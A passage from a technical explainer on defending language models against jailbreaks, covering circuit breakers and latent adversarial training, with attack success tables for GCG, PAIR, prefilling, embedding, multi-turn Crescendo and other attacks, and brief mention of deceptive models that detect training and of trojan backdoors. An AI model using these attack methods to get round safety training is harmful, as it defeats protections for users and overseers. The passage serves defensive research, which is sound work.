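The averages cover plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Six of the attacks work through the text of the prompt: human-written jailbreaks, translations into six languages, prompts from three automated systems (AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP-T), and strings that GCG finds using the model's gradients. A prefilling attack supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, which is easy with open weights and allowed by some companies through their interfaces. The remaining two need control of the model's internals. One alters the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and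 the other (RepE) shifts activations in a direction that makes refusal less likely.

Zou and colleagues judged the replies with HarmBench's classifier and checked the results by hand. For comparison, they included R2D2, a version of Mistral-7B adversarially trained against GCG. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, R2D2 | Mistral-7B, RR | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, RR |
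|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
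| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| RepE | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

R2D2 resists GCG, the attack it trained on, slightly better than RR does, but TAP-T still succeeds against it more than two thirds of the time. RR trained on none of these attacks, and none succeeds against it more than 23.3% of the time. This is good evidence that a defence aimed at harmful content can carry over to attacks its developers did not anticipate. Fluent rewording still helps attackers, though, since RR's two weakest results on Mistral are against PAIR and TAP-T, which both use a language model to reword the request.

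The Llama-3 average depends heavily on the three attacks that go beyond writing a prompt (prefilling, input embeddings and RepE). Without them, circuit breaking lowers the average from about 17.8% to 2.4%. That is still a large improvement, but the original model was already fairly hard to jailbreak with text alone.

The model had not been trained against these attacks, but its training data covered most of the kinds of harm they were used to request. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who had publicly doubted the original paper, spent a day running experiments with its released code. He noted that the kinds of task in the training data overlap heavily with those in HarmBench, even after near-duplicates are removed. He thought this was fair because developers want to prevent a limited range of harms. He also tried the Llama-3 model himself and found that it generalised to new misuse requests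 better than he had expected from the dataset.

The results for embedding attacks are the least reliable. Roger tried two versions of the attack on 50 requests and got success rates of 50% and 56%, compared with 9.6% in the table. He attributed the difference to relying on the automated judge without checking its verdicts by hand. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached 100% attack success on both models by altering the input embeddings, though they call this level of access unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models.

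Zou and colleagues also presented Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. The average attack success rate against Cygnet was 0.8%, and only the embedding attack ever succeeded. Because Cygnet mixes several methods, this result doesn't show how much RR contributed.

### Images and tool calls

The same approach worked on a version of Mistral-7B that accepts images. Zou and colleagues collected 133 harmful prompts, each with a picture, and altered the pictures to make the model comply. The original model complied with 91.0% of these prompts and the RR model with 14.3%. The RR model complied with 22.9% of those about illegal activity but none about hate speech or malware.

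Telling the original model to avoid harmful answers cut compliance from 77.4% to 12.0% when the pictures were unaltered, while RR cut it to 2.3%. When the pictures were altered, the instruction didn't help, and the model complied 96.2% of the time.

RR also reduced harmful tool use. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions that a model could carry out through function calls, such as sending a fraudulent email. Llama-3-8B complied with 58% of them before RR and 8% after. When they forced the model to begin its reply with a function call, much as a prefilling attack would, it complied with 82% before RR and 14% after. Without RR, a safety instruction lowered the 82% only to 78%.

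Zou and colleagues defend only against attempts to obtain content that a model should never produce, so an attack that makes an image model mislabel a harmless photograph is outside their scope. They also worked only on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and the model replies once, and this limit turned out to matter a great deal.

### Inside the model when the breaker trips

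When circuit breaking takes effect, the model's activations change direction relative to the original model's and usually become much larger in norm, starting at layer 10. Zou and colleagues examined when this happens in five comparisons across Llama-3 and Mistral, using three prefilled openings of harmful instructions. In four of the five, it happened while the model was still processing the opening, before it generated any text.

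The exception was the Mistral example with a disguised key word, where circuit breaking took effect only after the model had begun to write. The cosine similarities fell slightly, while the activation norms in the later layers grew much larger. With another opening, the norms increased clearly at layer 20 but not much at layer 10.

The activations' change in direction and their increase in norm don't always go together in size. For the disguised request, the increase in norm was the clearer sign that the activations had changed. Five comparisons are too few to show which of the two stops the model from answering.

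Zou and colleagues say that a model under attack commonly starts a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful. They do not report how often this happens. When they measured refusals, they counted improbable text as well as refusal phrases, because the model can produce gibberish when circuit breaking takes effect.

### The comparison with probes

If a model's activations show so clearly that it is handling harmful text, detecting this with a probe might make it unnecessary to change the model. Zou and colleagues compared RR with two kinds of probe on the unmodified models, each trained on RR's data and set to replace a reply with a refusal if it flagged any token. One probe was linear, so it separated harmful from harmless activations with a flat boundary. The other was an MLP, a small neural network with two hidden layers, which can learn a curved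 boundary.

A probe can always catch more harmful replies by flagging more replies overall. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers set each probe's threshold so that the probe refused about as many harmless requests as the RR model did, using real conversations from WildChat. They then tested plain requests and four attacks.

| Average attack success (%) | No added defence | Linear probe | MLP probe | RR |
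|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

RR did better overall than the probes on both models, although the gap on Mistral was small. On Mistral, the MLP probe did better than RR on human-written jailbreaks (5.2% versus 6.8%) and embedding attacks (13.0% versus 15.7%). On Llama-3, RR did better in every setting. The conditions favoured the probes, since the attackers did not try to evade them.

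This result surprised Roger, who had put a 70% probability on a well-made probe matching or beating RR with the same data. He conceded that he was wrong. He thought the linear probe was reasonable. It used the best layer for each model, strong regularisation (a penalty against fitting the training data too closely), and the highest score on any token instead of the average. He found that a small processing mistake had left the probe with less training data than RR, but he didn't expect the correction to change much.

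RR may outperform a probe because it trains many more parameters. Roger quickly tried a classifier that, like RR, used LoRA corrections, and it did worse than the linear probe. He suspected overfitting, since even a simple probe can solve the training task almost perfectly, and said he might not have searched the settings well enough. The result is therefore only weak evidence that RR's advantage comes from something other than the number of parameters it trains.

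### A classifier of harmful prompts?

The original paper describes a model that interrupts itself, but direct refusal was by far the most common behaviour Roger saw. He concluded that the RR version of Llama-3 is a surprisingly strong classifier of harmful prompts, and that RR probably owes its performance to a very good dataset and well-chosen settings. He argued that it would be odd if training on a proxy, such as the angle between activations, generalised better than training a classifier directly. He expected probes to perform as well as RR if as much work went into them.

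RR might turn into refusal training on Llama-3 because the retain set for that model includes refusals of harmful requests. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *X-Boundary* that the two losses together send most harmful activations to the region where refusals already lie. The RepBend method deliberately aims for consistent refusals instead of random text. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, include a loss term for this purpose that pulls activations on unsafe requests together.

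The timing of the breaker also fits Roger's view. In most of the comparisons by Zou and colleagues, it tripped while the model was reading, so the model had identified the harmful text before it needed to produce any. One of Roger's own examples fits too, in which the model declined to write a persuasive article in favour of a US military draft but would write one against it. This looks like a judgement about which texts are bad, though a slightly strange one. Roger had tried only about a dozen such prompts.

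Direct refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because Llama-3 already refused most plain requests before RR. Some of what Roger saw must come from that earlier refusal training. RR clearly added to its effect, since compliance with plain requests fell from 12.4% to 1.2%. The success rate of the RepE attack, which suppresses refusal, also fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. The attack would probably have succeeded more often if RR had only strengthened the existing refusal mechanism.

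Circuit-broken models also fail differently from classifiers. When a classifier misses a harmful request, the model's answer is intact. Simko and colleagues point out that a strong automated attack called REINFORCE gets circuit-broken models to produce many replies that HarmBench's judge counts as successful attacks, but these replies often begin to stutter later on and are mostly unusable. RR seems to have disrupted the writing of these answers even where it failed to prevent them. This evidence isn't decisive, because a classifier that checked every token and triggered late would damage replies in the same way.

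RR also beat the probes. Later work makes the draw Roger predicted more plausible, but doesn't settle the question, because nobody compared the better probes from that work with RR. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that carefully trained linear probes were about as robust as fine-tuned language models used as classifiers, on a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Changing the training loss and reading more layers both improved the probes. The approach had become common enough by then that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers had turned probes from diagnostic tools into active safety monitors.

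*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. A probe tuned on WildChat could therefore behave quite differently on other traffic.

The two accounts are easiest to tell apart on harmful requests that the model fails to recognise. The model should still produce nonsense if RR broke its ability to write harmful answers, but it should give a coherent, complete answer if RR mainly taught it to recognise harmful requests.

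### Conversations over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker works toward a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks fairly innocent by itself. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, ran Crescendo, an automated attack of this kind, against the RR version of Llama-3-8B that Zou and colleagues had released. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. The automated scorer counted 54.2% of the attempts as successes, only slightly fewer than for the original Llama-3. The average in the single-turn evaluation had been 3.8%.

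The scorer was sometimes wrong, so Bullwinkel and colleagues also carried out five attacks by hand and confirmed that each met their criteria for success. In these cases the model gave a real answer, so RR had not removed its ability to give one.

To see how the model represented its own final reply, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes to distinguish activations on RR's harmful forget set from those on its harmless retain set. The probes classified 99.9% of new tokens correctly. They mostly classified the final reply of a multi-turn attack as harmless. When the model was given the same reply with only the last exchange before it, it usually represented much more of the reply as harmful, and this share tended to fall as the researchers restored the earlier turns. This is what we would expect on Roger's reading, in which the circuit breaker didn't trigger because the model didn't represent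 the text as harmful.

Probes on the original Llama-3 had an accuracy of 99.7%, so the model's activations already separated the two kinds of text before RR. RR seems to have made that distinction much more prominent in the activations and tied the model's behaviour to it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also put a whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into a single message. The activations on the final reply were nearly identical to those from the multi-turn version. So the difficulty is the long, innocent-looking context rather than the number of turns. RR's training examples were short requests and answers, and a long context changes how the model represents what follows.

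*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) complicates this account. It studied three ordinary chat models under three multi-turn attacks and found that the models' activations separated harmful from benign conversations more clearly as the attack went on. This difference was only weakly aligned with the direction associated with attack success. Husieva and Alvarez read the activations at the end of the attacker's message, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues read them on the model's reply, which may explain much of the disagreement. They also point out that the earlier analysis rests on five hand-made attacks with one framework. They did not test a circuit-broken model. If the finding carries over, an RR model misses these attacks because it learned to respond to harm as it appears in single messages, and a version trained on conversations should do better.

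Lu and colleagues added harmful multi-turn exchanges to the forget set and retrained three models with the ordinary representation rerouting (RR) loss. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 58.5% to 16.5% for ActorAttack, from 34.0% to 10.0% for Crescendo, and from 25.0% to 0.5% for RedQueen. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B improved by similar or larger amounts. The training conversations came from the team that built ActorAttack, so the results on Crescendo and RedQueen are better evidence of generalisation. The retrained models also refused many more harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues reduced these refusals by adding a loss that separates refusals from harmless text on sensitive subjects.

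Results for the standard version vary a lot depending on who runs the attack. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a circuit-broken Llama-3-8B against five multi-turn attacks and found an average success rate of 17.0%, compared with 45.6% for the undefended model. Crescendo succeeded 18.9% of the time, about a third of the rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues found. The two groups used different harmful requests, and probably different attacking models and criteria for success. Even against the undefended Llama-3, Crescendo succeeded 61.0% of the time in Gong and colleagues' tests and 34.0% in Lu and colleagues', so no single figure deserves much weight. RR appears to help in conversations, but less than against single messages. It cut the average success rate by about 63% in these tests and by 90% in the original evaluation.

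Gong and colleagues then combined circuit breaking with their own defence, which rewrites the model's replies so that an attacker's automated judge scores the attack's progress incorrectly. The average fell to 3.0%, lower than with either defence alone. Their own defence only interferes with attackers who refine their prompts against the defended model, and they expect it to do little against someone who prepares the prompts on another model first.

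## How latent adversarial training works

Circuit breaking trains on harmful text collected in advance, and it can miss a request if the context produces activations quite different from those in training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) generates its own difficult cases. An optimisation procedure, called the adversary, searches for a small change to the model's activations that makes the model misbehave. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change.

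### Why attack the activations

Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave. The search is slow because it can only swap one token for another, not adjust a token slightly in a useful direction. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations instead. These are vectors of numbers, so an adversary can compute which small change would most worsen the model's behavior and make it directly.

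Some failures are also very hard to trigger with a prompt. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022), an early proposal of the method, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well only because it detects that it is in training. To expose the deception, a developer would have to write an input that makes the model act as if it were already in use. Changing the activations might produce the same internal state as that input would, without anyone having to find it.

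Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on image classifiers and on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They argue that a model's representations become more compressed and abstract as the input passes through its layers, so a failure that is hard to find by searching through possible inputs may be easier to find by perturbing those representations. They use the perturbations to stand in for prompts that nobody anticipated, not to defend against an attacker who can edit activations.

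Perturbing activations only approximates the effect of a real jailbreak prompt. Some perturbed activations correspond to no possible prompt, so LAT may train the model against activations that will never occur. Casper and colleagues limit this by clipping the perturbed activations to the range found in the current batch of data. A real jailbreak may also move the activations further than the adversary could during training, so LAT doesn't guarantee protection against jailbreaks.

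### The two loops

Split the model at one layer. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers up to that point, which turn a prompt $x_i$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model assigns a high probability to the desired reply $y_i$. The objective that Casper and colleagues used is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\ y_i\big)$$

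The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation $\delta_i$ that makes the desired reply least likely. The outer minimisation changes the weights $\theta$ to make that worst-case loss as small as possible. The L2 norm $\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2$ is the perturbation's length, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum allowed. Without this bound, the adversary could overwrite the activations completely, and no training would help.

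The inner problem has no exact solution for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start with a perturbation of zero or close to zero.
2. Run the model and compute how the adversary's loss changes with each entry of the perturbation.
3. Move the perturbation a short step in the direction that helps the adversary most.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to length $\epsilon$. This is the projection.
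5. After a fixed number of repetitions of steps 2 to 4, hold the perturbation constant and update the weights so that the model behaves well with it in place.

Suppose a model's activation on a harmful request has only two entries, $h = (2, 1)$. A refusal readout $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ turns it into a margin, and the model refuses if the margin is positive and complies if it is negative:

$$w \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$$

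The adversary lowers the margin fastest by moving directly against the readout. Because the readout has length 1, each unit of movement lowers the margin by 1. With steps of length 1 and the perturbation's length bounded at 1.5, the first step gives the perturbation $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The second gives $(-1.2, -1.6)$, which has length 2, so the projection shrinks it to $(-0.9, -1.2)$. The activation becomes $(1.1, -0.2)$ and the margin falls to 0.5, so the model still refuses.

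With a bound of 3, the perturbation can reach $(-1.8, -2.4)$. The activation becomes $(0.2, -1.4)$ and the margin is $-1$, so the model complies and the weights now need to change.

In a real network the best direction changes as the perturbation moves, so PGD takes many short steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical configuration with 16 steps of PGD within a bound of 6, followed by 4 updates to a set of LoRA corrections.

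Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret the size of a perturbation or to choose a bound on it in a principled way. LAT was also sensitive to the choice of layer.

### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

The adversary in the objective above is untargeted, so it succeeds whenever the model fails to give the desired reply. A perturbation that makes the model babble can do as well as one that makes it explain how to build a bomb. This suits developers who do not know what failure to expect. Casper and colleagues used untargeted latent adversarial training against trojans, hidden behaviours that appear when the input contains a secret trigger, without using the triggers in training. However, some configurations made a trojan more entrenched.

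Developers often do know what they want to prevent. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore introduced targeted LAT, in which each training example has a prompt $x_i$, a harmless reply $y_i$ and a harmful reply $\tilde{y}_i$. The adversary looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely:

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\ \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

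Training then updates the weights to make the harmless reply likely with $\delta_i^{*}$ in place. In the jailbreak experiments, the model's loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{defence} = -\log P(y_i \mid \delta_i^{*}) - \log\big(1 - P(\tilde{y}_i \mid \delta_i^{*})\big)$$

The first term of the loss pushes the model towards the harmless reply, and the second pushes it away from the harmful one. The adversary minimises the same loss with the two replies swapped.

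Sheshadri and colleagues also tested an adversary optimized only to prevent the refusal. The resulting models were nearly as robust to most jailbreaks as those trained with targeted LAT, but much less robust to prefilling and GCG.

Targeted LAT can be added to other training methods. For unlearning, the adversary perturbs the model's activations to lower its loss on the forget set, which in effect works to restore the knowledge, while the outer loop trains the model to suppress the knowledge despite the perturbations. When Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with RMU, they got the best results by perturbing the layer just before the one whose activations RMU redirects. When they perturbed one layer earlier, they had to use a smaller bound on the perturbations, because a larger one kept RMU from suppressing the knowledge at all.

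*AGT^AO* (2026), an unlearning method with a similar adversary, deals with instability by delaying the attacks. Training starts with a warm-up period of unlearning without attacks. After that, the adversary attacks only when the gradient of the unlearning loss is small. Starting the attacks too early makes the gradients oscillate more.

### Positions, layers and harmless data

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the activations only at the prompt's tokens. The adversary optimises its perturbation with the harmful reply following the prompt, and the model then trains on the harmless reply. Both steps use the same prompt, but the replies differ in wording and often in length, so a perturbation at the tenth token of one reply has no natural counterpart in the other.

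Researchers choose which layers to perturb by trial and error. Casper and colleagues perturbed a single early layer, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers at once, each with its own bound. They settled on four layers spaced roughly evenly through the network, which were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in the jailbreak experiments. Perturbing several layers may work better because later layers could learn to cancel a perturbation that always enters at the same place. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses LAT to stop models from leaking information and follows a similar spacing, with perturbations at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the model's depth.

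A model that refuses every request would do very well on the defence loss. To prevent this, training also includes harmless requests, with the adversary switched off. One option is to train the model to reproduce the replies in a dataset of ordinary conversations. Another is to penalise any change in its predictions on such data, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities $P$ and the tuned model's probabilities $Q$ for the next token $v$:

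$$\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the original model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is about 0.51.

Sheshadri and colleagues used ordinary conversations for Llama-2 and the KL penalty for Llama-3, and found that the penalty generally worked better. They suspect the penalty preserves more ability when the model's replies are already better than those in the dataset, because it does not train the model to imitate worse ones.

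### Two ways to restore the margin

Suppose that the toy activation $(2, 1)$ is the sum of two contributions from earlier layers. A refusal signal contributes $(3.2, 2.6)$, which adds 4 to the margin. A harmful computation contributes $(-1.2, -1.6)$, which subtracts 2. The weight updates could strengthen the refusal signal by 50% or delete the harmful computation.

| Toy model | Refusal signal | Harmful computation | Margin | Margin after a perturbation of size 3 | Margin with the refusal signal deleted |
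|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Stronger refusal | 6 | −2 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| No harmful computation | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Both changes make the model refuse under attack, with the same margin. The LAT loss depends only on the output, so it is the same for both, and training favors neither. The difference appears only when someone deletes the refusal signal. The model with stronger refusal then complies as readily as the original, while the other no longer has the harmful computation it would need to comply.

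Training could also succeed without distinguishing the two contributions. If it doubled the whole activation to $(4, 2)$, the margin would again be 4, and a perturbation of size 3 would again leave a margin of 1. Because the bound on the perturbation is a fixed length, the same attack is weaker relative to longer activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT can remove the circuitry responsible for unwanted behaviour. Models represent features more abstractly in their activations than in their input, so they expect training against perturbed activations to act on the behaviour itself, whereas ordinary fine-tuning may only mask it. This is plausible because a model that reliably refuses during ordinary training seldom enters the state in which it would write a harmful answer, so training does little to change what happens there. The adversary repeatedly pushes the model into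 that state. But the model could meet the training objective just as well by strengthening its refusal signal instead of removing the circuitry, as the toy case shows.

They say their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis, and they left the analysis of mechanisms to later work. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that LAT changes how a model represents refusal, so strengthening refusal is probably at least part of what LAT does.

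### Perturbing the input embeddings

A closely related method perturbs the input embeddings instead of deeper activations. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues developed a targeted version called CAT in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), at about the same time as the first LAT work on language models. The adversary takes ten steps and can move each token's embedding by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. As in targeted LAT, the loss pushes the model towards a safe reply and away from a harmful one, and it includes a term for ordinary conversations. Unlike targeted LAT, CAT lowers $\log P$ of the harmful reply directly. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried the $\log(1 - P)$ form instead, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

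The training mostly protected against attacks written in text, even though perturbed embeddings generally match no real word. However, PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma in the same way but without an adversary, it became no more robust, so the perturbations were essential.

CAT's main advantage is that it needs less computation. R2D2, the earlier method that trains against GCG, needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model to make one adversarial example, while CAT needs 10 of each. On one A100 processor, updating Mistral-7B on a single batch took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT.

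Xhonneux and colleagues also introduced CAPO, which trains the model to prefer the safe reply more strongly than the original model did, up to a fixed amount. This limits how far the model drifts from the original, so CAPO does not need a separate dataset of ordinary conversations.

Later work has used similar designs. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which also trains on some attacks made of real text and takes a similar time to run. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why perturbing embeddings protects against text prompts.

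LAT and embedding attacks also work together. The main jailbreak-resistant models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained used both.

### Reducing the cost of the inner loop

LAT takes much less computation than searching for text attacks, but every PGD step still runs the whole model forwards and backwards. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that eight PGD steps account for about two thirds of LAT's computation, and it reduces the computation in both loops.

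The inner loop uses a smaller surrogate, built by removing 25% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks. The surrogate keeps the neurons whose activation and gradient are both large, since these matter most to the attack. The adversary finds its perturbation on the surrogate, and training then applies it to the full model. On Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the GCG attack succeeded 33% of the time after training with this surrogate and 95% of the time when the removed neurons were chosen at random. Removing half the neurons raised the rate to 89%, even when they were selected by activation and gradient.

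For the outer loop, He and colleagues freeze all the original weights and train a small low-rank correction to the activations at one layer. The correction has to cover many tokens, because attention can carry the effect of an attack from an uncorrected token to a corrected one. Extending it from the last token to the last 20 tokens lowered GCG's success rate on Pythia from 61% to 26%. The correction worked poorly when placed late in the network.

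Together, the two changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, and the number of trained parameters was 0.0118% of the model's total. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three models, the saving was only about 16%. GCG attacks on that model succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% under standard LAT. All these tests used classifiers, for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, so they don't show how well the method would protect a chatbot.

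The correction lowered GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 15% without changing any of the original weights, so deleting it would restore the undefended model exactly. This bears on the removal hypothesis because it shows that LAT's objective can produce substantial robustness without removing anything.

### Training on personality traits

Another 2026 variant, *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues), keeps the adversary but replaces harmful requests with 66 short statements, mostly from personality questionnaires. The model learns to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and to disagree with undesirable ones, while the adversary perturbs its activations to produce the opposite answer. The idea is that a model with a robustly decent character will also refuse harmful requests.

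On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the average rate of harmful compliance across several benchmarks from 6.9% to 2.6%. On Llama-2, the version tuned to preserve ability lowered GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%, while standard LAT lowered it to zero.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues revised the method in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026). They trained the model only to disagree with undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", and used no harmless conversations or KL penalty. On Qwen3-8B, 30 training steps brought the success rates of plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak close to zero, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Standard LAT used 4,947 harmful prompts and did worse in this comparison, but Merzouk and colleagues stopped its training early, when general ability began to fall.

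Mistral-7B, which has much less safety training, is a harder test. Eight steps with the same settings reduced attack success by 82% on average, but the model still complied with 33% of plain harmful requests, down from 79%.

A model trained to disagree might refuse more requests of every kind. On harmless questions written to sound harmful, the revised method raised Qwen3's refusal rate from 53% to 66%, compared with 99% for LAT. In the earlier version, the rates were nearly the same, at 97.3% for the personality method and 99.6% for LAT, so the improvement may depend on the model or on the revised training.

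In the same experiments, Merzouk and colleagues varied the adversary's settings. When they perturbed one layer at a time, layers 8 to 16 worked best, but perturbing several layers together achieved the same robustness in fewer steps. Raising the perturbation bound above 1 brought diminishing returns, although they used a bound of 6.

It is not clear how much the traits themselves matter. Le and colleagues found that training Llama-3 on reversed answers made it more vulnerable to the TAP attack, which succeeded 38% of the time, up from 26% before training. But on Qwen3, Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed answers, shuffled answers and irrelevant traits could all eventually produce low attack success rates, while severely damaging the model's general ability. Some of the apparent robustness in those cases may come from that damage.

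The training contains no harmful requests or answers, so it more likely strengthens a general tendency to reject bad behaviour than singles out dangerous knowledge for removal. Merzouk and colleagues suspect that disagreeing with undesirable statements suppresses a fairly narrow direction in the activations, but have not tested this. They propose training a probe to compare that direction with the one for refusing harmful requests.

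## What latent adversarial training changes in practice

A low attack success rate can't show whether LAT strengthened a model's refusals or removed the computation behind its harmful answers. In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted LAT against jailbreaks, backdoors and unwanted knowledge in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They measured only how the trained models responded in the jailbreak and backdoor tests, but for hazardous knowledge they also measured how easily it came back, which is better evidence of whether LAT removed it.

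### Jailbreaks

The jailbreak experiments used the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. To build the training data, the researchers had Mistral-7B write harmful requests, Zephyr-7B answer them, and Llama-2 refuse them. On Llama-2 they compared four defences:

- refusal training alone
- R2D2, the older method that trains against GCG's text attacks
- refusal training with an adversary that perturbs the input embeddings
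- the same, with LAT's adversary also perturbing the activations at four layers

On Llama-3 they tested only refusal training and the full combination.

Each model was tested against six attacks. The two not yet described are AutoPrompt, an older gradient-based search for token strings, and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The many-shot attack was combined with GCG. The table gives attack success rates in percent, as judged by StrongREJECT. The trained models' figures are averages over three training runs. Compute is the number of forward and backward passes relative to refusal training.

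| Model and defence | Plain request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 0.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 | 46.4 | – |
| Refusal training | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 45.6 | 1 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 44.1 | 6,558 |
| Embedding adversary | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 44.8 | 9 |
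| Embedding adversary and LAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 45.4 | 9 |
| Llama-3, original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 | – |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 | 1 |
| Embedding adversary and LAT | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 9 |

On Llama-2, the combination with LAT matched or beat every other defence on five of the six attacks and used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2. The number of passes doesn't reflect how much of the work can run in parallel. It used about 36 times fewer processor hours, which is still a large enough reduction to make adversarial training practical for groups without the compute to run R2D2.

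It is less clear how much of the robustness came from LAT. The embedding adversary alone lowered the average success rate over the six attacks from 11.2% to 1.7%, and adding LAT lowered it to 1.1%. On PAIR and prefilling, the differences between these two defences are smaller than the uncertainty from having only three training runs, but LAT's advantage against GCG is clearer. The Llama-3 results don't show how much each method contributed, because no Llama-3 model was trained with the embedding adversary alone.

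The absolute rates also depend on the judge. PAIR's success rate against the embedding-trained Llama-2 was 17.7% under HarmBench's classifier and 3.0% under StrongREJECT, though the defences' relative performance was similar under both. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that even StrongREJECT overcounted successes, since in some cases most of the replies it flagged may have been false positives. They also attacked the LAT-trained Llama-3 by hand and found it fairly hard to jailbreak, but still managed it with a prompt in ordinary language.

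The side effects looked small in these tests. Llama-3 lost 2.5 points on MMLU, while refusal training alone did not lower its score. Llama-2 lost one point on MMLU, and its MT-Bench score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.63 to 0.59. Both models still answered at least 96% of the harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. Later tests with trickier harmless prompts gave much less favourable results.

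### Backdoors with unknown triggers

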